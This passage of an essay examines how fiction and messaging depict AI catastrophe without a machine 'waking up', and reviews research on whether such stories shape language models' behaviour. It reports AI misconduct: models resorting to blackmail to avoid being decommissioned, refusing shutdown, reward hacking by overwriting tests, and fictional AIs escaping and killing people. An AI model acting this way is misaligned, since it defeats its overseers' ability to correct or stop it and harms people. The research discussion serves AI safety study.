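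skluug argues as well that a famous film can help a cause. The philosopher Toby Ord has said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, together with news of a comet striking Jupiter, helped win support for work on asteroids. That is a single example, and Ord himself wasn't optimistic about repeating it for other risks.

Piper and Harris objected to the comparison because of the robots' hatred, but hatred isn't Skynet's motive in the first two *Terminator* films. The awakening is more misleading, and a better reason to object. People who expect a Skynet will watch for the moment when a machine becomes self-aware, and they may relax when an expert tells them that it hasn't. Both sides focus mostly on hostility instead. skluug quotes the line about self-awareness from *Terminator 2* but discusses only what Skynet does next.

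A speaker could accept most of both arguments by saying that Skynet has an understandable reason to resist shutdown, and that a machine could have the same reason without waking up. This acknowledges the resemblance while correcting the most important part of the plot, the awakening.

### What tests of the messages have found

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of telling people that an AI could be dangerous without being conscious. The closest research had almost the opposite aim.

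The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to explain social issues, wanted people to think about biased data and regulation instead of robot takeovers. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are."

In focus groups and interviews, this wording changed how participants talked about the danger. Some had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. The statement that AI isn't conscious seemed to reassure them, and they began to describe AI as a technology that people can control. The institute counts this as a success. The statement may well be true, but if the argument for AI danger is right, these participants were wrong to stop fearing a takeover just because they no longer expected an awakening.

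The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. According to the FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the focus groups had 36 participants and the relevant round of interviews had 50. Neither the focus groups nor the interviews had a comparison group, and the interview texts also covered topics such as corporate power and human involvement in AI.

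The institute came close to a proper test in a survey experiment with 1,557 American adults. One group read the definition of AI as pattern-finding, and another read the same definition plus the clause about consciousness. Everyone then rated statements such as "AI can develop a consciousness," but none of the statements was about people losing control of AI. The institute hasn't published an effect size for the added clause. The experiment had six messages and a group that read nothing, so each group had about 220 people. That was enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, but not a much smaller one.

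The FrameWorks Institute's other results suggest that short texts have modest effects. Comparing AI to an echo raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm. Agreement rose by 6.5 percent when the text also discussed who holds power in society, and by 1.75 percent when it discussed only bias. No comparable figures exist for comparisons to paperclips, ants or missiles. In August 2026 the institute turned its advice into a toolkit for campaigners and policy leaders, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*.

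It also isn't clear how many people need the correction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey of 1,101 Americans, of whom 342 disagreed with the statement and explained why. These were their main reasons, and some people gave more than one.

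| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Five percent is about 17 people, and not all of them mentioned consciousness or feelings. One used the awakening story as reassurance, writing that AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because AIs "don't experience actual emotion". A few others may have thought the same without writing it down. But most of these skeptics had a different objection, and none of the six comparisons answers the objection that climate change is more urgent.

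Rethink Priorities didn't analyze why people agreed with the statement, so the survey can't show how many of them feared an awakening. The same problem affects surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of existential risks. Since December 2022 it has asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. In one survey of 300 people, 24 percent named AI, and 34 percent did in a later update. The answer "robots" counts as naming AI, so someone thinking of Skynet and someone thinking of misalignment would both count as aware.

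Warnings raise concern, at least immediately afterward. In an early study, the Observatory showed news articles or videos about AI risk to 500 American and Dutch participants, in ten groups of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports a pilot in which people spent about three minutes on educational material and 79 percent said they were more concerned. Neither study compared these participants with people who saw something else, and participants could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which had a comparison group, headlines about existential threats had only a small effect.

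Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how an extinction story relates to their own lives.

A real event may persuade people better than a warning or a comparison. In the summer of 2026, Engagious (2026) ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. In the first round, people heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account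 of the Hugging Face break-in, and it reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect".

That account was true and did not depend on a machine waking up. But the firm had also rewritten other parts of the script, and some participants in the second round had probably already heard about the break-in on the news.

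## Fiction and games in which no machine wakes up

Writers have told stories in which machines cause disaster without waking up since at least the 1940s. The trouble starts when a machine follows an instruction too well, treats a war as a game, copies itself without limit, or learns an aim in training that nobody chose.

### An instruction obeyed too well

Jack Williamson published the novelette "With Folded Hands ..." in 1947. The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left him worried that well-meant inventions might have disastrous results. His robots, the humanoids, have a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in a small American town and take over the chores, which people enjoy at first. Then the humanoids begin to prevent anything that carries a risk, and use drugs and brain surgery to make unhappy people content.

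Their inventor, Sledge, built them after his earlier discovery led to a terrible war. He no longer trusted people with power, so he made sure that nobody could tamper with the directive. When he sees what the humanoids are doing, he can't change the directive either, so he tries to destroy their central brain. He fails, and they operate on him too. The humanoids have no grudge against anyone, and they follow the directive as well as they can.

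The same kind of mistake drives *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game that Frank Lantz, then director of New York University's Game Center, released in October 2017. The player plays as Bostrom's paperclip-making AI. The screen is almost all text and numbers, starting with a paperclip count of zero and a button that makes one paperclip.

The player sells the clips for about 25 cents each and uses the money to buy wire and, soon, machines that make clips automatically. For a while, money is the obvious thing to maximize. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a review in Rhizome, reports that players have to retrain themselves to care about clips instead.

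Human trust becomes a resource after 2,000 clips. The AI's supervisors award points of Trust as production grows, and the player spends them on processors and memory. Solving human problems earns more points. According to the players' guide on Fandom, a cure for male baldness is worth 20, solving global warming 15, world peace 12 and a cure for cancer 10.

A player with 85 points can also start giving the supervisors money. Each gift buys one point. The first costs $500,000 and the price doubles each time, so buying the last 15 points this way would cost about $16.4 billion.

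At 100 points the player can release the HypnoDrones, which the AI has built and kept in reserve. This project's description is "A new era of trust", the same phrase used earlier for a project about human values. The drones end human control of the Earth, and people disappear from the screen along with money, customers and Trust.

The game never shows what happens to them. But a screen from the next stage, reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, lists 5.9 octillion grams of "available matter". That is roughly the mass of the Earth, so it presumably includes everyone on the planet. When the variable "humanFlag" in the game's source code is 0, the player uses gifts from the drone swarm instead of Trust to get new processors.

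| Stage | What the player manages | Where people are |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Wire, prices, advertising, Trust | Customers, rivals and supervisors |
| Earth | Electricity, drones, factories | Gone from the screen |
| Space | Self-copying probes | Gone from the screen |
| Ending | The AI's own remaining parts | Gone from the screen |

In space, the player has to trust machines in turn. Probes with more Trust can do more, but some undergo "value drift" and stop working to make paperclips. In one screenshot, nearly 8 percent of the probes had drifted (5.9 octillion of 77.6 octillion). The drifted probes fight back, and the player has to defeat them to finish turning the universe into paperclips.

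When almost no matter remains, the drifters' leader, the Emperor of Drift, offers the player exile in a new universe, where the game starts again. A player who refuses wipes out the drifters, then takes the AI apart, including its probes, factories, processors and memory, to get the last of the wire. The game ends with 30 septendecillion paperclips (a 3 followed by 55 zeros) and the button from the first screen.

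### How the player ends up doing the reasoning

Players take over the world without being told to, because the takeover is one of many purchases that make the number rise faster. They also soon adopt three of the five means on Bostrom's list without being told to: they gather resources, develop technology and add processing power. In space, they also defend their goal by destroying the probes that no longer share it. Vice points out that people play most strategy games this way.

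At the end of the game, the AI's memory and processors are the last matter left, and it turns them into clips as well. It had preserved them only because they helped make more clips. A machine with a will to live would refuse. This is probably where the game most clearly corrects the Skynet story, and players take the AI apart themselves, one button at a time. The writer in Vice felt fear and grief while doing it.

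Lantz told PCGamesInsider.biz, in *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, that he wanted "playable philosophy". He planned from the beginning for the AI to cure cancer to prove its loyalty and then throw its human keepers "under the bus" as soon as it could. He also told GamesBeat, in *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, that such games let people feel what it is like to be a disembodied intelligence ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal. An intelligent person who stays up late making imaginary paperclips gets some experience of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

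Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, argues that the game's rules make players think like the computer. Most games hide their arithmetic behind a hero, but in this one the hero is a computer and play consists entirely of arithmetic. He compares the opening to *Lemonade Stand*, an old business game for children, and suggests that the resemblance lulls players into trusting the game. He supports this with a line from Bostrom about resisting any change to the goal, which he takes to describe people, although Bostrom's paper is describing a machine. His point about the harmless opening still holds without the quotation.

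The game makes the argument that AI is dangerous easy to follow, but it isn't evidence that the argument is right, because Lantz built the conclusion into the rules. The supervisors always take the money, the HypnoDrones always work, and no project lets the player make a reasonable number of clips and stop.

The comparison between player and machine also fails in one respect, because a player cares about things besides paperclips and so can close the browser. Schmalzer himself concludes that player and computer partly withdraw from each other, however mechanical the playing becomes.

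### A war treated as a game

*WarGames*, the 1983 film that Reagan watched at Camp David, begins with a drill in which some missile officers don't turn their launch keys. The military replaces them with a computer that has spent years simulating nuclear wars to learn how to win one. A teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into it by accident and picks "Global Thermonuclear War". He hangs up, but the computer keeps playing. When he asks whether this is a game or real, it replies, "What's the difference?" Meanwhile, it searches for the codes that would launch real missiles.

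The computer's goal is to win, whether or not the missiles are real. It has not turned against people or acquired a new goal. Its builders gave a program designed for simulations control over actual weapons, but did not program it to distinguish a simulated war from a real one.

The operators in the film also can't disconnect the computer, though not because it has a survival instinct. The machines in the missile silos are set to treat a loss of contact as the destruction of headquarters and launch. People designed the system that way so that an enemy couldn't disarm it with one strike.

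In *WarGames*, the teenager saves the world by making the computer play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates every nuclear war it can think of, finds no way to win and gives up. The ending is happy but not very reassuring, because the computer never learns that killing people is wrong and would presumably have used a winning strategy if it had found one.

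The plot of *WarGames* doesn't need a mind in the machine, but few viewers probably left thinking about that, because the film encourages them to imagine one. The computer is called Joshua, after its designer's dead son. It has a voice, and by the end it seems like a child who has learned a lesson.

OpenAI's agents also moved from an exercise to a real target, Hugging Face, even though many of them recognized the difference. So a machine that can tell a test from reality isn't necessarily safer than Joshua.

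### Swarms and aliens with no inner life

In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), the dangerous machines aren't even intelligent. A spaceship's crew lands on a desert planet to find out what killed the people on their sister ship, and discovers that it was clouds of tiny metal insects. One of the scientists works out that the insects descend from robots that an alien ship left behind millions of years earlier. The robots competed for energy and materials, and small, simple ones that could form a swarm when threatened outlasted the cleverer ones.

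A single insect can do almost nothing, but a cloud of them produces a magnetic field that erases human memories and leaves men as helpless as babies. The ship's officers want revenge, but Rohan, the navigator, comes to see that there is nobody to take revenge on. Boudry made an exception for this kind of machine when he argued against instrumental convergence.

The video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) has a similar disaster in its backstory. A company run by a billionaire named Ted Faro sells military robots that can build more of themselves and burn plants and animals as fuel. One swarm stops responding to commands. Faro has advertised the robots as impossible to hack, and nobody can regain control of them. Within about a year and a half, they consume all life on Earth. The machines are doing what he designed them to do, except that they no longer take orders.

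The swarm causes a catastrophe without waking up, but the rest of the story is more traditional. Scientists build a wise and loving AI called GAIA to restore life after the swarm has finished. Centuries later, a mysterious signal turns GAIA's component programs into independent beings with their own wills. One of them, now more or less awake, tries to wipe out life again and becomes the villain the player fights.

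Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006) is about aliens, but it has probably the best-known fictional treatment of intelligence without consciousness. A human crew contacts an enormous alien object that calls itself Rorschach and chats in fluent, friendly English. The crew's linguist eventually decides that it understands none of the conversation. It has learned from human radio traffic which replies usually follow which remarks. The creatures inside it can outthink the crew, although they apparently experience nothing.

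In Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, consciousness may waste energy and make people slower. The aliens seem to treat human talk about feelings as an attack, because it takes up the listener's time and carries no useful information. Watts wrote the book long before ChatGPT, which readers can now compare with the aliens. The novel gives a detailed picture of intelligence without experience, which makes it harder to assume that anything clever enough to be dangerous must be conscious. It doesn't show that such intelligence can exist in reality.

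### Aims that come out of training

Williamson's inventor wrote down his robots' goal, but in some recent stories the goal comes from training, as it does in real AI systems. Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) follows a program called HQU through a single training run that its researcher has left going overnight. HQU earns rewards in many kinds of simulated tasks and learns that seizing control of its surroundings usually solves the problem.

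HQU then reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy that makes paperclips. HQU is good at predicting text, and it notices that its own situation matches Clippy's. It puts the chance that it is Clippy at 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000. But Clippy could take over the world and set its own reward as high as it liked. On a simple calculation of expected reward, that chance is worth acting on if the possible reward is more than 100,000 times the usual one.

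HQU begins to favor actions that Clippy would take, such as learning to hack. It counts these actions as further evidence that it is Clippy, and its estimate of the probability rises to 0.1 percent and then higher. HQU breaks out through a badly written website, steals cryptocurrency and spreads to a billion devices. Within a week its successor is better than people at most things, and it kills everyone so that nothing can interrupt its reward. The narrator says that HQU knows its makers would call this cheating and "just doesn't care".

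The story uses the language of waking at its two turning points. When HQU forms the concept of being an agent in a world, the narrator says that "HQU now has an I", which describes situational awareness. When the copies have spread, the narrator says "The Clippæ wake up", which mostly means that a lot of computers have started running the same program. A reader in a hurry could still take both lines to describe an awakening like Skynet's in Terminator 2.

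Near the end, the narrator insists that the machine isn't really conscious, that it only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", and that its actions are "fake-actions". The paragraph ends with "(The deaths, however, are real.)" It reads as a parody of critics who think a machine with no inner life is harmless, and the joke works whether or not they are right that the machine has none.

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains a series of AI researchers by rewarding success at their tasks. One of them, Agent-4, comes to care about succeeding and about making AI progress, and treats its makers' other wishes as constraints to work around. When the company finds evidence of this, the reader can choose between an ending in which the company slows down and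 one in which it races on. In the second ending, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 because people are in the way.

Yudkowsky and Soares put a similar story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI, Sable, develops preferences its company never intended. It escapes, gathers money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease that makes people depend on AI for treatment. The book presents this as one way things might go, not a prediction. Both stories apply the argument's second step to how developers build AI today, which Williamson could not have done. But they need many invented details, and a critic can find one of them silly without addressing the argument.

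### What a story loses without a villain

A story without an awakening has no enemy who can explain himself, so most of these writers put something else in the enemy's place. *Horizon Zero Dawn* has Ted Faro, whom players can hate, Williamson has Sledge, who is remorseful, and *Universal Paperclips* has only the player. Pacific Standard's *Clicker Games, Capitalism, and the End of Work* criticizes such games for keeping people clicking without giving them a story they would enjoy imagining, since hardly anyone dreams of making paperclips.

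The science fiction writer Charles Yu thought the game's lack of a story was its point. In a comment quoted in 50 Years of Text Games, he said that humans won't be the protagonists of a machine takeover and that there is "no reason to think it will resemble a story at all". He may be right, but his view is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reach a large audience with a story.

Audiences may also read a villain into these stories. The Rhizome review treats the paperclip scenario as a horror story about accumulation and criticizes Bostrom for leaving out the economic system behind the race to build AI. Another critic found the parallel with capitalism hard to escape. Lantz agreed in his PCGamesInsider.biz interview that the game has such themes, so this isn't a misreading. But someone who thinks the paperclips stand for corporate greed may conclude that a better economic system would solve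 the problem, and that wouldn't fix a badly trained machine.

Even Lantz's game, *Universal Paperclips*, includes some human feeling. The player can name battles and build a monument to the fallen probes, which New Normative's *Use neuro-resonant frequencies to influence consumer behaviour* describes as a "mindless army of automatons". The drifted probes have also had something like an awakening, since they were tools that acquired purposes of their own and rebelled against their maker. The game therefore contains a small robot uprising, which the player sees from the side of the machine that didn't wake up.

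### Who these stories have reached

Some of these works have found large audiences. *WarGames* took nearly $80 million in American cinemas, and Sony has sold more than 20 million copies of *Horizon Zero Dawn*. About 450,000 people played *Universal Paperclips* in its first 11 days, and the total has since reached two million. *AI 2027* has far fewer readers than the games have players, but its readers include JD Vance, who mentioned it in an interview in May 2025, when he was vice president.

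Hollywood has mostly kept the awakening story. According to the publicity for *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), its military robot loses interest in taking orders as it becomes more self-aware. In *Tron: Ares* (2025), a program built as a soldier develops feelings that make it kinder, and it turns against its owner. *Mercy* (2026) is closer to Williamson. An AI judge gives a detective 90 minutes to prove that he didn't murder his wife, and he is in danger because people have given a machine the power to execute him.

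Sales figures don't show what anyone learned. Yudkowsky praised *Universal Paperclips* for helping people understand something "very, very, very not human", but he had already believed the argument for years. After playing, the Vice writer explained instrumental convergence accurately, then applied it mainly to markets, governments and the media. The Rhizome reviewer still found the scenario remote, and doubted that such a clever machine would fail to understand its makers or see no use for people. The Vice and Rhizome writers are professional critics, so they may have thought about the game more than most players did.

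Lantz didn't intend to alarm anyone. He told the Bailiwick Express that he is an optimist and that many people misunderstand Bostrom, who argues that a disaster is possible, not that it is likely. A player could therefore fully understand the game without becoming more worried.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the game changes what people believe. A test wouldn't be difficult, because *Cookie Clicker*, a popular game from 2013, has similar rules but no AI. Researchers could randomly assign people to play one of the two games for a few hours, then ask them whether a machine has to feel anything to be dangerous.

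## What the stories do to the models trained on them

Language models learn to predict text from a large share of the internet, which includes novels, film scripts and decades of argument about *The Terminator*. If someone tells a model that it is an AI, that its operators are about to switch it off and that it has a way to stop them, the situation resembles the middle of a familiar story. In many versions the AI fights back, so the model may do the same. In a fictional example, Gwern Branwen's HQU reads about an evil AI and decides that it might be that AI.

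*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gave an early hint that this can happen. Influence functions estimate which passages in a model's training text made a particular answer more likely. The researchers asked a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to consent to being shut down. It refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. One of the passages the method identified as influential came from a sequel to *2001*, in which a man keeps his hand near a cutoff switch and wonders whether the computer HAL is lonely. The method gives only estimates, and this one concerns a single answer.

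The researcher Alex Turner warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that if people keep writing that AI will turn on its makers, models may learn that this is what an AI does.

The model could continue a story about an awakened machine, and do what that machine does, without being conscious itself. The text it continues can also be nonfiction, such as a safety researcher's careful account of how an AI might deceive its makers.

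### Learning from descriptions

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea at Anthropic in early 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers had a language model write documents claiming that Claude often does this, and others claiming that it never does. None of the documents demonstrated the behavior.

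In the largest model tested, reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on documents about a cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5 percent after training on documents about an honest one. Another model showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why. Further training like that given to commercial models removed almost all of the increase in the worst behavior, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program.

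Anthropic also reported an accidental case in its system card for Claude Opus 4. When testers asked an early version of the model "How are you?" in a format borrowed from an earlier experiment, its response included a reminder to dismiss concerns about animal welfare and protect the interests of Jones Foods, a chicken company invented for that experiment. About 150,000 transcripts of the experiment had ended up in the model's training text without the instructions explaining that the setting was fictional.

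Anthropic ran several small follow-up tests and judged it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behavior more broadly. So the case shows that a model can pick up a role from safety research, but it is weak evidence that the role made this model more dangerous.

### Training the same model on different stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment so far. The researchers compared versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. The baseline learned from ordinary web text. For another version, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL.

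For other versions, they kept the ordinary text and added documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well or misbehaves. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, which Claude wrote from a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor share the developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 used new situations to test whether the effect carried over.

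| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, new questions | Covered questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AI added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

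The fall from 45 to 9 percent is the paper's main result, and the similar fall on new questions means the models hadn't just memorized answers. The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent only brought the model to about chance, and the score didn't rise on new questions. But when the researchers saved the documents about misbehaving AIs for the end of training, and used about a tenth as many, the model chose the misaligned option much more often than chance.

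The last column shows the results after the researchers trained the models to be assistants, using example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. They also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that instruction, the model that had learned from well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 13 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the baseline, so most of the benefit remained.

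Oddly, the model trained throughout on documents about misbehaving AIs ended up better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. However, the documents added late in training did lasting damage.

The models were small, and they were tested by choosing between two lettered answers. They weren't capable enough for a test in which an AI reads email and acts on it. The researchers could afford only one training run for each version, and their assistant training left out several methods that leading companies now use. The safety examples in that training dealt mostly with people misusing AI rather than AI deceiving people.

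The experiment is weaker evidence about science fiction than its results might suggest. The filtered model is the closest test of the effect of existing text, but the filter removed news and research about AI as well as stories. The baseline model also had the strongest tendency to favor whichever option came first. That tendency pulls a score toward 50 percent and may explain some of the gap.

Tice and colleagues tried fiction on its own by adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These had far less effect than the targeted documents. The researchers think one reason may be that most of the words in a novel are about scenery, plot and other characters. If so, novels about evil machines may also have little influence, but the researchers didn't test that.

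### Why Claude chose blackmail

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for why the company's own models resorted to blackmail in the test with the fictional affair. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or Claude might have carried over habits from other parts of its training. The third possibility is that safety training didn't cover this kind of situation, so Claude fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on.

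They think Claude 4's behavior in the blackmail test was largely due to a gap in its safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the test put Claude in charge of an email account. They think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI character to act. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that some of its good behavior was tied to the character Anthropic had trained it to play.

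The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training. The first three rows of the table show an average over the blackmail test and two similar ones, and the last row shows the blackmail test alone.

| Extra training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An AI declines temptations much like those in the tests | 22% | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its values | 22% | 3% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 22% | About 1% |
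| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories of admirable AI | 65% | 19% |

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. The experiment in the last row started with a model that had little other safety training, so its figures aren't comparable with the rest.

Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and they narrated the AI's thoughts and feelings as it set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm. None was about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents cut the rate of bad behavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. As in the awakening story, the AI has an inner life, but it isn't hostile. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure why the stories work, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

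This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behavior, but it doesn't show that other stories caused the blackmail, because the training could have helped whatever the cause was. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" got its expectations about AI from science fiction, but they didn't test this by training a Claude without science fiction. Claude could also have learned blackmail from books that don't involve AI, since people blackmail one another over affairs in many of them.

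The models' written reasoning also fits another explanation. In one example, the model wrote that its goal was to serve American interests and that it could no longer do so if it were decommissioned, which is an example of instrumental convergence. The model may have learned this reasoning from a story or from an essay about AI risk, or worked it out from the goal in its instructions. The test doesn't show which, because all three would lead to the same email.

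Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, while Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. The perfect scores call for some caution because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar ones.

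Later models may also have learned about the test itself, and a model that recognizes the scenario may behave well for that reason alone. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models whose original training predated the test's publication, so those models could not have known about it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* cites a finding that in some evaluations Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80 percent of the time, while Sonnet 4 inferred it less than 10 percent of the time.

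Kutasov and colleagues add that they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they haven't tested. They also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in partly to such training, so better stories might have done little to prevent it.

### What the headlines said

On X, Anthropic said it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text includes news, research and forum posts as well as novels. Headlines mentioned only stories and left out Anthropic's uncertainty, as in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

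The Next Web conceded further down in its article that the explanation might be incomplete. But it also said the AI characters in the new training stories face the same kind of situation Claude faced in the test, although Anthropic had specifically said they don't.

Elon Musk replied to Anthropic's post with "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then added "Maybe me too" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Maybe me too*). He was probably joking, but he was right that warnings about AI are part of the internet text in question.

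Others thought Anthropic was making excuses. Vermes, in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, complained that the company would rather blame the internet than its own poor training. The complaint is only half fair, because Anthropic's post also said that its later training at the time hadn't improved the behavior, and the technical report attributes the behavior mostly to that gap.

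### Whether writers or laboratories should respond

If descriptions of dangerous AI can make AI more dangerous, one response is to publish fewer of them. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew this lesson from the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Turner disagrees, although he takes the danger seriously. He added a notice to his own essay headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", and wrote that self-censorship would make too little difference among trillions of tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

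The amount of training data supports his view. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens to their small model's training, roughly as much text as 40,000 full-length novels. The part they saved for the end would alone fill nearly 4,000. No novelist writes that much, and only the developer decides what a model is trained on last.

The Jones Foods case shows that a research group that publishes 150,000 transcripts in one distinctive format is in a different position. Anthropic now puts machine-readable markers in the transcripts it releases so that developers can leave them out of training, and the markers don't affect human readers.

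The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has an obvious stake in the question. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before the 2026 experiments, argues that later training shapes a model's values much more than the text it is first trained on does. It compares relying on that text to locking yourself in a self-driving car that takes its destination from everything people have ever written, then begging people not to mention Death Valley.

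The evidence since then is mixed. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, assistant training more than undid the effect of bad examples spread throughout the text, but not the effect of bad examples that came last. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post also anticipated Anthropic's explanation, suggesting that a model falls back on characters from its original training text when it meets something its later training didn't cover.

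Laboratories can filter stories and papers about misaligned AI out of the training data, label them as bad examples, or add many good ones. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches about 90 percent of the problem text. Filtering may still be worthwhile for descriptions of security measures. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that an AI which had not read such descriptions would have to work out for itself how to get around its overseers, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice.

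Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples improved models' general behavior far more than filtering did, though adding the examples also lowered the models' average score on ordinary ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Many of the examples show an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it, which a model can't learn from text that never mentions harm.

A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article rejects the whole approach. The writer argues that machines in fiction resist being switched off for the same reason real ones would, instrumental convergence, and that nobody can stop an intelligent AI from understanding this. The writer is right that this reason to resist doesn't come from stories. But Tice and colleagues designed their questions so that the misaligned option would help with a wide range of goals. Examples of AI behaving well still reduced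 how often their small models chose that option on new questions, from 40 to 6 percent.
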